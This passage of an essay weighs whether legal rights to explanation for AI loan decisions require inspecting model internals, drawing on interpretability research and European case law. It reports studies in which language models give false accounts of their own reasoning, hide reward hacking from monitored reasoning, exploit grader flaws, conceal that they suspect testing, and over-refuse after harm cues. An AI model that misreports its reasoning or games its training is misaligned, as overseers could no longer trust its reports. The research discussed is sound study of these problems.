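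The nearest approved version of the letter might replace "since March" with "from March" and score 501. That would be a true counterfactual explanation, and it would probably alarm the bank's supervisor, but the applicant couldn't act on it. She needs something like "the model treated your letter as a sign of unstable employment".

The bank can test that from the outside. It could have someone write twenty versions of the letter that make her employment clearly stable and change nothing else, then see whether the scores rise. This works well if someone already suspects that employment is the issue. Otherwise, the bank could vary countless other things about the letter and may never try the right one. Wachter and colleagues themselves say that counterfactuals may not be enough where it is important to understand how a system works, so they want interpretability research to continue.

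## The view that only the inside of the model shows the actual reasons

The bank can test a covering letter by rewriting it, but it learns only about the versions somebody thought to write. People who want to examine the model's internals regard this as a general weakness of explanations built from inputs and outputs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), calling opacity "literally a legal blocker" to some uses of AI. He gave the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions.

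Amodei cites no statute, and the claim goes further than the wording of the American and European rules, neither of which requires an account of a model's internals. Opacity would rule out a model entirely only if Chung and colleagues' strict reading of US credit law is right and input-level methods fail to isolate the main factors in a decision. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since Amodei hopes that interpretability will give the company an advantage in industries where customers value explanations. But he doesn't want governments to make companies look inside their models yet, because it isn't clear what such a law should require.

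The argument for opening the model doesn't depend on Amodei's reading of mortgage law. It goes roughly like this:

1. The law entitles people to the true grounds of a decision, and a plausible account of it is not enough.
2. Tests on inputs show how a model behaves on the inputs somebody tried, and it may behave differently on others.
3. A model that writes out its own reasons may write false ones.
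4. Therefore, anyone who wants the true grounds has to examine the computation.

American credit law is the best support for the first step, because it requires the reasons in an adverse action notice to be accurate. The notice needn't mention a mechanism, but a defender of this view can accept that. The bank would tell the applicant about her missed payment in the same words as before, and keep the mechanistic finding on file as evidence that what it told her was true.

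### Two models that pass the same tests

Suppose the bank is choosing between two neural networks, A and B. Both treat income and debt as the earlier formula did. Both also contain a missed-payment feature, which is active when the payment record shows a missed payment, and a reminder-fee feature, which is active when the bank statements show a reminder fee, which lenders charge for a late instalment. Model A deducts 40 points if the missed-payment feature is active. Model B does not use that feature and deducts 40 points if the reminder-fee feature is active.

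The bank tries both models on 10,000 old applications. In these files every missed payment led to a fee, and nobody paid a fee for any other reason, so the two models give identical scores. The bank also tests counterfactuals. To keep the altered files realistic, its testers remove both the missed payment from our applicant's record and the fee from her statements. Her score rises from 460 to 500 in both models. Whichever model it buys, the bank will tell her that it refused her because of the missed payment.

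An analyst with access to the internals can tell the two models apart by activation patching. The analyst runs each model on the altered file and records the values of both features, then runs it on the real file and replaces one feature's value at a time with the recorded one.

| Feature overwritten | Model A's score | Effect in A | Model B's score | Effect in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 500 | 1 | 460 | 0 |
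| Reminder fee | 460 | 0 | 500 | 1 |

An effect of 1 means that the patch closes the whole gap of 40 points. Model A's refusal depended on the payment record and model B's on the fee. The bank's explanation is therefore accurate if the bank uses model A. If it uses model B, it has named a factor that the model didn't score, even though the applicant did miss a payment.

The patches also indicate which applications would get different results from the two models. Overwriting only the missed-payment feature leaves a network in roughly the state it would be in for somebody with a fee and no missed payment. A man with the same income and debts might always have paid on time, but once been charged a reminder fee by his lender by mistake. Model A would give him 500 points and approve the loan, while model B would give him 460 and reject it. If the bank tells him the reason was a missed payment,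 he will check his payment record, find nothing wrong, and not know to ask about the fee.

Critics of this view reasonably reply that the bank didn't test enough. There are only four combinations of missed payment and fee, and the old applications contain two.

| Missed payment | Reminder fee | Model A | Model B | In the old files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 500 | 500 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 460 | 460 | Yes |
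| Yes | No | 460 | 500 | No |
| No | Yes | 500 | 460 | No |

Running the last two rows would have revealed everything that the patching did, without anyone examining the inside of either model. Testing every possible application would show exactly whom each model accepts. If two models made the same decision on every application, their internal differences would never affect an applicant, and it is hard to see why a court should care about those differences.

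But somebody has to think of testing the fee separately from the missed payment. A file with 30 yes-or-no details has more than a billion possible combinations. Changing one detail at a time takes only 30 runs and would have caught model B, but it can miss factors that matter only in combination. The model's internal features can suggest which test is worth running, and the bank can then run it in the ordinary way. This use of mechanistic findings is more modest than the one the fourth step of the argument calls for, and probably easier to defend.

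Patching also leaves cases untested. The result above holds for one applicant's file, and model B might well use the payment record for self-employed applicants. Patching also put the network in a state that none of the 10,000 applications had produced, so it could have behaved in a way it never would on a real file. Running the model on the man's actual application would check for this.

### Following one answer through a model

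The example was easy because the two features were known in advance. In a real network an analyst has to work out which of millions to patch. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic for drawing up candidates. A network's individual units, its neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce what the neurons contribute, using a much larger set of features of which only a few are active at once. These features are usually easier to recognise. For one particular prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one and to the output:

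contribution of s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a feature for Texas has an activity of 4, and its weight towards a feature for saying "Austin" is 0.5. The Texas feature then contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the input of the "Austin" feature, which is the sum of the contributions from all sources. A diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph. It differs from the attributions that lenders use because it also scores what internal features contribute to one another.

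A complete graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Removing the weaker parts typically cuts the number of nodes (features and other elements of the graph) to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. This often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group related features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

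A graph like this describes the substitute network, so it is a hypothesis about the real one until someone tests it by intervening on the real one. Lindsey and colleagues took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The test works like the patching of the loan models, with Oakland as the contrast. The result is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. An observer who saw only the answer "Austin" couldn't have known whether the model had done this or repeated a memorised phrase.

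### When a model gives its own reasons

Many credit models produce only a score. A bank could instead use a language model that writes a paragraph explaining its recommendation. This would take much less work than tracing circuits, but the paragraph may not describe what the model did.

Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum at about 92. In parallel, another group computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had used the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph of its computation showed no such procedure.

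Goodfire, an interpretability company, has described another model's addition circuitry, which also solves several small problems in parallel. To add 6 and 8, it finds the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, among other numbers, and combines them. Neither model adds the way a person would on paper.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to add in one way and learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and nothing forced the two to agree. The false account does little harm in this case, because carrying the 1 is a valid way to show that the answer is 95. A false account of a loan refusal would be worse, because it could lead the applicant to correct a factor that played no part in the decision.

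Their second case is closer to that. They asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. In one version, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. In another, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model then wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. According to the attribution graph, it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to find an intermediate result that would lead to that answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8.

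For comparison, they gave the model a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64. Here the graph showed it working out the root of 64, and the user's suggested answer did not affect its result. A reader might find both pieces of written reasoning equally credible, but only the second described how the model got its answer.

This is strong evidence that a model's stated reasons can be false, but weaker evidence that people must look inside the model to find out. Lindsey and colleagues also varied the user's suggested answer, and in the cosine problem the model's working followed the suggestion each time. This input-output test would have exposed the model's dependence on the suggestion by itself. They also had a clear idea of what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial.

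Google has reported a less artificial case from training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with it in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

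Those percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's answers. If the 26% means growth in the number of hacks, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. But in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

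A bank could easily make the same mistake by training a model to write reasons that its compliance department liked. The written reasons might look better while the model kept making decisions the same way. However, Google's evidence came from comparing the model's solutions with its written reasoning. It therefore also supports the third step of the argument, but doesn't show that anyone had to examine the model's internals.

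The case for looking inside would become stronger if models did more of their reasoning without writing it down, and this seems to be happening. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers are also trying to use circuits to check what models write. The method in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces a small circuit for individual sentences of the written reasoning and looks for places where the text departs from the model's internal computation.

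### How many decisions the methods can explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this was an impression rather than a measured rate. They published only successes, and even those explained a small fraction of the mechanism. There doesn't seem to be a newer published figure, so nobody can say with much confidence what the share would be for a current model or for loan applications. If it were still a quarter, a bank that refused 1,000 people could give some explanation to only 250 of them, even though a right to an explanation would cover them all.

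Some of the failures occur because the substitute network only approximates the original model. In a test on a small 18-layer model, the largest substitute network predicted the same next word as the original for 50% of prompts, after Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy. When they study a single prompt, they add corrections that make the two outputs match exactly, but this doesn't guarantee that both networks reach that output in the same way. The corrections have no interpretation, so a bank that relied on such a graph to explain a refusal would leave part of the refusal unexplained.

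The 2025 graphs also left out attention, the process by which a model selects information from earlier in the text. They could show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model had selected it, so Lindsey and colleagues couldn't explain what made the model use the hint in the cosine problem. With a loan application full of documents, the main thing to explain would often be why the model selected certain information. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs four months later to explain attention by the features involved.

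In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions it was given. When researchers added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. Looking inside the model, the researchers found that harm-detecting features were interacting with a refusal feature in a way that drew attention away from the correct answer. When they used steering to suppress that single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

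This looks much like the question about the covering letter. One sentence changed the outcome, and the researchers could identify the feature it worked through. An outside test would have shown that the sentence mattered, but not that it worked by drawing attention away from the correct answer. However, Anthropic asks readers to treat the result as early, and the model was already a year old.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that the substitute networks may be unnecessary. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes that neurons looked jumbled mostly because of fixable faults in older networks and weak tools, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that people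 can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. The Information's article *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it.

If Cammarata is right, analysts could study the bank's model directly, which would remove one of the main doubts about attribution graphs. But even with a description of every neuron, they would still have to show which neurons mattered for a refused applicant, compared with an approved one, to explain the refusal.

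Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of models, by breaking a network down into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. Over the past year, Lindsey writes, it has shifted towards research that can help with safety soon, such as monitoring models for unwanted behaviour they don't put into words and finding the causes of particular incidents. Lindsey attributes the shift to urgent needs and does not present the older aim as a mistake. Still, a legal rule that presupposed complete accounts of large models would rely on something that one of the leading teams no longer treats as its priority.

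The need for access to a model's weights also limits who could use these methods in a dispute. In May 2025 Anthropic helped release tools that let anyone trace circuits in supported models with public weights. Its examples were small models with one or two billion parameters. An applicant's expert could learn the technique on these models, but couldn't apply it to the bank's model unless the bank or its supplier handed over the weights.

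### From a circuit to a reason

Even a correct circuit has to be translated into something a lawyer can use. The best published example for this purpose is probably medical. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, features for pregnancy and, less strongly, for blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned. The preeclampsia features then activated features for symptoms that would confirm it. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

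A lawyer could use this explanation almost unchanged, because it shows why the model pursued one diagnosis rather than another, in words that a doctor would use and could dispute. The model's written rationale also included preeclampsia, so its stated reason was right in this case.

The evidence was less clear in another case from the same study, in which the model considered a man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles. It suggested asking about chest pain, and its written reason was that the answer could reveal an immediately life-threatening heart condition. The graph contained features for that condition, but the man's symptoms contributed only weakly to them. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was weighing that diagnosis against another, which a court might want to know if the man later sued.

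Researchers can sometimes trace the circuit behind an answer and still not know the reason for it. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, one of which was that it gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the grader's flaws contributed only a little to this answer. A separate tendency to mention chocolate whenever recipes came up contributed most. Yet when the researchers suppressed the features for the grader's flaws, the answer changed to "vegetables".

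Whether the model in the chocolate example was trying to please its grader depends on how we judge its reasons. It was mostly acting out of habit if we go by the size of the contributions, but the grader's flaws were decisive if we go by what would have changed the answer. Lenders already face this ambiguity about a model's inputs when they choose "principal reasons" from Shapley values or from counterfactuals, and looking inside the model raises it again about the features. The example is fairly good evidence that there may be no single list of "actual reasons" to find.

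The vocabulary of mechanistic interpretability is a further obstacle. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan (2024), then working at the US lender Discover, used activation patching to study how GPT-2 small identifies possible violations of fair lending law. They found that five attention heads played a significant part, three in favour of the answer and two against. This locates the computation, but a compliance officer still wouldn't know what those heads responded to in the text, and a regulator could do little with the information that head 2 in layer 10 was important.

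Newer tools are meant to generate verbal explanations automatically. *ADAG* (2026) describes groups of components in an attribution graph by what activates them and what they promote, then uses the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise the descriptions. Its experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B on tasks such as naming state capitals and giving harmful medical advice.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary prose. One language model turns the activity into text, a second turns the text back into activity, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the texts revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this. A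 judge could read such a text without technical training. But the method doesn't directly reward the text for being true, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other means. The text also describes what information the activity carries. It might show that the bank's model had inferred an applicant's occupation from her letter, but not whether this affected her score.

The labels are interpretations, whether people or software write them. Lindsey and colleagues call some of theirs very rough. One of their Texas features responds mainly to text about the state's law and government, which didn't matter for the question about Dallas, but a similar imprecision could matter a great deal in a credit decision. Suppose the reminder-fee feature in model B also responds, more weakly, to overdraft charges and to the word "overdue" in a letter. The bank might call it "reminder fees" or "signs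 of financial difficulty". An applicant can dispute a particular charge if she is given the first description, but has very little to check if she is given the second. Advocates of opening the model still have to show that analysts can choose between such names on the evidence, and that the chosen name would count as a reason under rules written for factors like income and length of residence.

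## The views that the law wants a justification, or a different answer for each asker

Suppose analysts have correctly named every feature in the bank's network. A man with sound finances emails the bank to ask for €8,000, and his phone, from an invented brand called Talvi, adds "Sent from my Talvi" to the end of his covering letter. The network gives him 470 points, so the bank refuses him. The analysts trace the whole computation and find a feature that responds only to the brand name, with a small circuit leading from it that takes 40 points off the score. When they patch in that feature's activity from the same application without the phone's line, the score rises to 510, an effect of 1. They check this account against every application the bank has ever received and find no exceptions.

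Nobody can explain a real network this well. But even a perfect account would answer only some of the man's questions. It would explain why the bank refused him rather than approving him, and why his neighbour, who has the same finances but a different phone, got the loan. It wouldn't explain what his phone has to do with repaying a loan, or why the bank should be allowed to use it as a reason to refuse him. Some legal scholars and philosophers think the main legal question is whether the bank can justify its rule. Others think the right explanation depends on who is asking.

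### Following a rule and making sense of it

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two complaints that people often treat as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can work out how it would treat a given case. It is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but can't give a sensible explanation of why those rules should hold. The Talvi rule is still nonintuitive, even though the analysts have made it easy to follow.

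Lenders had rules like this long before neural networks. Selbst and Barocas take one from a 1980 article by Winnie Taylor on American credit law. A real scoring system gave people 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 after six months, and 27 after a year and a half. They could not get back to 39 until they had lived there for seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas use the system to illustrate complexity, but anyone could look up their own points in it. It is much harder to explain why someone who moved in last month should be a safer borrower than someone who moved in two years ago.

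People who want to open up models often assume that they will recognise a bad rule when they see one, and sometimes they do. Selbst and Barocas describe a medical model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Doctors could see that this was a bad guide to treatment. Asthma patients had done better because they came to hospital earlier and got faster care. But if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, even an expert wouldn't have known whether to discard the result.

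An intuitive explanation can also satisfy people too easily. In another well-known example, a classifier used snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal had been pictured in the snow, and either version would have made a convincing story.

People can easily invent explanations for the Talvi too. Its owners may have less money, although the network already has their incomes, or they may be careless people who never change their settings. The circuit can't show which explanation is right. Suppose the network learned from files that included 2,000 Talvi owners, of whom 144 (7.2%) defaulted, compared with 3% of everybody else. Talvi owners may be riskier borrowers. Or 1,200 of them may have borrowed during a promotion in phone shops, where staff skipped the usual income checks. If 120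 of those people defaulted (10%) and only 24 of the other 800 did (3%), owning a Talvi made no difference to the risk of default.

The files contain no record of the promotion, so they could be identical in both cases. Training on them could then produce the same network, with the same circuit taking off 40 points. An analyst who studied only the network could not tell whether the bank had at least a statistical reason for its rule or had made a mistake.

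### Asking for the reasons behind the design

Selbst and Barocas therefore want companies to record how they built a model and to let others examine the record. It should cover the company's goals and constraints, how these affected the model, and how people use the output. Our bank would have to say whether it meant to reduce defaults, raise profits or reach borrowers whom other lenders overlook. It would also have to explain why it fed whole emails into the network, including signatures, and whether a loan officer looks at narrow refusals. The record could be a public impact statement, as US environmental law requires, or it could stay private until a litigant or regulator asks for it. Article 35 of the GDPR already requires private assessments of high-risk data processing.

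Sometimes the objection to a lender has little to do with its model. Selbst and Barocas describe a predatory lender that uses an ordinary prediction of default to find people in underserved communities who will accept excessive interest rates. Analysts could explain that prediction perfectly and still miss the problem, which is how the lender uses it.

They also imagine a lawsuit over a credit model that relies on social media data and disproportionately refuses Black applicants. Suppose the law accepted only factors with an intuitive link to repayment. The engineer on the witness stand could say only that the data showed a connection, and the lender would lose. With proper records, the engineer might be able to show that adding the social media data had made the racial gap smaller, or that more sensible factors were too expensive to measure. Selbst and Barocas don't claim that these reasons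 should always win, only that a court should hear them. (Such a suit would be harder to bring today, since the 2026 rule removed the effects test from Regulation B.)

Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with records. The company also writes its own records, so a bank that expects a lawsuit can document a careful process that led to a bad rule.

The view that the law wants a justification is only partly right as a description of current law. A US lender can name a factor without explaining it, so "make of phone" might be an accurate reason in an adverse action notice. This fits Selbst and Barocas's complaint that American credit law and the GDPR deal almost entirely with inscrutability. The duty to justify comes mainly from other rules, such as discrimination law, and an explanation helps only if it gives someone enough information to make a claim under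 those rules.

Engelfriet (2025), in *An Uninterpretable Right*, argues that legal explanations presuppose "causal intelligibility and normative justification", meaning that people must be able to understand what caused a decision and that there must be good grounds for it. In Engelfriet's view, most modern machine learning systems can't meaningfully provide either, so the rights in the GDPR and the AI Act are reassuring but misleading. Engelfriet proposes a four-part test of whether an explanation is legally adequate, called the "legitimacy bridge", based on the principle that transparency must be linked to justification.

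The Talvi circuit would meet the causal requirement about as well as anything could, so if mechanistic interpretability succeeds, it weakens that half of Engelfriet's objection but not the other. Engelfriet does allow that explanations may help people audit a system, which is probably where a circuit would be most useful. But the American notice is a counterexample to the general claim that a legal explanation must justify the decision, because the notice doesn't have to.

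### What people need in order to object

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from what people need to be able to do. One of its examples is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate its teachers. The city fired some teachers partly because of their scores, and they could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

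Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to put their interests to those who make the rules, plan their lives around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This matters most when people can't realistically avoid an institution that has power over them. Credit is a reasonable example in societies where people need private property to carry out their plans. The interest supports a right to explanation only if explanations protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose a burden that nobody could reasonably reject.

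An intentional explanation gives the reasons on which somebody acted. A normative explanation gives the reasons that count in favour of an act. A causal explanation can cite anything that produced the act. If Aruna doesn't collect her friend from the airport because she is ill, her illness is the cause but not a reason on which she acted. Similarly, the Talvi circuit caused the refusal, but nobody at the bank ever decided that Talvi owners were a bad risk.

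Vredenburgh thinks decision-makers owe people causal and normative explanations of their rules, and that free experts should provide the causal explanations at the level of the whole population. The bank would presumably have to say how often the brand name turns an approval into a refusal, and why it thinks this is justified. It could measure how often this happens by running its old applications with and without the signature. Neither explanation requires anyone to trace a circuit in the model for one man's application.

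Public bodies often have to give reasons for their decisions, and the purposes of that duty are close to Vredenburgh's. The article cites two from UK law: reasons show others how the body is likely to decide in future, and they tell a person whether there are grounds for an appeal. Suppose a public lending agency used the same network and told the man that his email signature had lowered his score by 40 points. This is a terrible reason, but giving it would serve both purposes, because other applicants would know what to expect and he would know what to challenge. The agency could therefore explain its decision properly and still lose an appeal because of the explanation.

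How far such duties reach into an AI system is still unclear. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, a study of the duty as applied to EU bodies, calls it a useful starting point that leaves several aspects unresolved. In the United States, Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, expects judges to have some influence. If judges start to demand explainable AI as part of an agency's reasons, agencies will presumably use it routinely in case they are sued.

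Some philosophers doubt that a right to explanation is the best protection. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No Right to an Explanation* (2025) that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary by MINT Research, a group both are affiliated with. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the reasons for wanting explanations require something that may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

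The Talvi case gives this suggestion some support. The bank could lend to a few hundred Talvi owners whom its network would have refused. If they repaid as reliably as other borrowers, the rule would be wrong, even if the bank's records supported it. This test would reveal a mistake that the circuit can't, but the bank would first have to know that it was refusing people because of their phones.

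### Finding the real ground first

A court can't decide whether the ground for a decision was acceptable until it knows what the ground was, and this is the best reply to everyone who puts justification first. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who makes the same point about models in general, that people can't begin to discuss whether a model's grounds are acceptable if nobody can interpret it.

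The bank's records might be honest and complete and still not mention phones, because its engineers wanted the network to learn from covering letters and no one thought about the last line. Selbst and Barocas could largely set this problem aside in 2018, because most credit models then used factors that experts had chosen by hand, such as length of employment, and the experts could be asked why they chose them. If a network forms its own features from whole emails, the bank may have rules it doesn't know about, and asking why the model was designed that way won't uncover them.

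A justification can also be sound but unrelated to how the decision was made. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, give the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. One can justify stopping as lawful and safe without describing how the car turned its inputs into a decision. But the same justification would apply if the car had stopped only because of a faulty sensor. A passenger who wanted to know whether the car would stop next time would need to know what caused it to stop this time.

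American employment law already distinguishes between a justification for a decision and the actual reason for it. An employer accused of intentional discrimination can offer a legitimate reason for its decision, and the worker can then try to prove that this reason is a pretext. Suppose the man with the Talvi had also missed a payment two years ago, and the bank told him that this was why it refused him. A missed payment is a legitimate ground for refusing a loan, but if the network had ignored it and counted only his phone, the missed payment would not be the reason he was refused.

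A simpler test can often establish the real ground. Anyone who suspected the signature could delete it, rerun the application and see the score rise to 510, although they might need the internal feature to suspect it in the first place. Once the bank knows about the rule, keeping it is a decision that needs a reason, and the circuit can't provide one. Selbst and Barocas would agree with most of this, since they call solving inscrutability "a necessary step" and deny only that it is enough.

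### Different answers for different people

A judge deciding whether the bank acted lawfully needs the bank's reasons, but judges are not the only people who ask about a refusal. Zhou and Danks, in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, conclude that there is no single kind of intelligibility, because people with different interests and goals need different kinds. On this view, one has to say whom an explanation is for before asking whether the law requires an account of inputs, internals or justifications.

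Circuits make poor explanations for the people a decision affects. A post on a Cardiff University blog, *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), gives the example of telling a rejected job applicant that "Neuron 164" sent a signal to "Neuron 167", which may be true but is of no interest to the applicant. The post recommends a counterfactual explanation that picks out the "ideal point of intervention". The ideal change depends on the person, since most people can't double a down payment but others can do it with one phone call.

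The post also argues that a simple explanation can be true. A driver can truthfully say that the engine died because he forgot the clutch, even though this leaves out nearly everything about how engines work. Leaving out details does harm only when it changes which intervention the explanation suggests. We can use this test to judge how much the bank has to tell an applicant.

For the man with the Talvi, the ideal intervention is to delete the last line of his email, which would get him the loan. This is excellent advice, but it doesn't help him if he wants to complain that the rule is unfair. Even one person may therefore need different explanations for different purposes.

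*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) works out what several areas of European and German law would require. Company directors who rely on a model can be personally liable to the company for a careless decision, so they need to check whether the model's recommendation is plausible. Applicants need to understand the decision in their own case well enough to question it. For developers under product safety law, and for operators who may be liable for damage, the behaviour of the whole model matters more than any single decision.

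Fresz and colleagues compare these needs using 17 properties of explanations and of the process that produces them. Two of these properties are correctness, which is another name for faithfulness, and coherence, which is agreement with what people already believe. The Talvi circuit is entirely correct but hardly coherent. An applicant may find it baffling, but a director should find it very useful because it is a good reason to stop relying on the network.

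Circuits would probably best serve expert examiners, who have the time and training to use them. A supervisor could ask whether the same feature affects other decisions, and an investigator could compare the network before and after the update in which the feature appeared. But Fresz and colleagues conclude that current methods don't fully meet the requirements of any area of law they studied, and that correctness is one of the main weaknesses.

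### Who checks the simple explanation

If the applicant gets one plain sentence and the experts get the circuit, someone has to check that the sentence is true. The applicant can't, so he has to trust the bank or an expert who has examined the network. The experts then return to the dispute about whether outside tests are enough. Fresz and colleagues suggest that using several explanation methods can help reveal errors, but note that there is no established way to resolve conflicts between the methods. Two experts might also give different accounts of the same circuit.

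Judging explanations by what suits each audience is also risky. Gyevnar and colleagues expect that measures of trust and intelligibility will matter most for people without technical knowledge, and objective correctness for companies that provide AI systems. If a bank tested its letters only by how much applicants trusted them, a reassuring falsehood could score better than the truth about the Talvi.

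The bank will also often be the one that decides what each person needs. It could tell the man to apply through its website, where there is no email signature. He would get his loan and never learn about the rule, and the bank would go on refusing other Talvi owners. A court or authority that can see material the bank withholds from applicants might notice the problem, but only if it has a reason to look. Vredenburgh's free experts would help more, because they would work for the people who want to complain.

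If explanations depend on the asker, a letter to an applicant doesn't need to describe a circuit, and applicants' inability to use circuits is no reason to withhold them from investigators. That still leaves open what counts as good evidence of the real ground for a refusal. All the explanations of one refusal have to be consistent with the same facts, and experts still have to establish those facts.

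The four views take the legal question to be different things, so different findings would count against them.

| View | What it takes the legal question to be | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs are enough | What could this person correct, contest or change? | A case that turns on a difference between two models which no practical test of their inputs can reveal |
| Only the internals show the actual reasons | What inside the model produced this decision? | Competent analysts reaching conflicting accounts of one decision on equally good evidence |
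| The law wants a justification | Was the bank entitled to decide on this ground? | Courts settling such cases on what the model computed, without asking why the bank built or used it that way |
| The answer depends on the asker | What does this person need to know, and for what purpose? | Applicants regularly failing to contest bad decisions because only the experts received the technical account |

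## What European courts have required

European courts have so far dealt with credit scores and ride-hailing apps, in disputes about formulas, weights and uninformative letters. Nobody seems to have presented them with a finding from mechanistic interpretability. But they have had to decide what an explanation must contain, and some of their wording bears on whether it must describe the computation. In the leading ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved".

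### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments and had produced this one, to explain the logic behind it. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

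The company had told CK only a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that CK couldn't understand from this how her score had come about. The judgment became final, but the company sent nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had done enough. CK then sued in the Administrative Court of Vienna.

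That court found clear signs that the company's account was false. The information the company had sent CK, including the score, showed very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to hand over. The expert listed four things, which are easy to picture in the case of the woman who asked our bank for €8,000, as long as the bank still uses its simple formula.

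| Item on the expert's list | What the bank would disclose |
|---|---|
| Personal data used | Income €30,000, debt repayments 45% of income, one missed payment |
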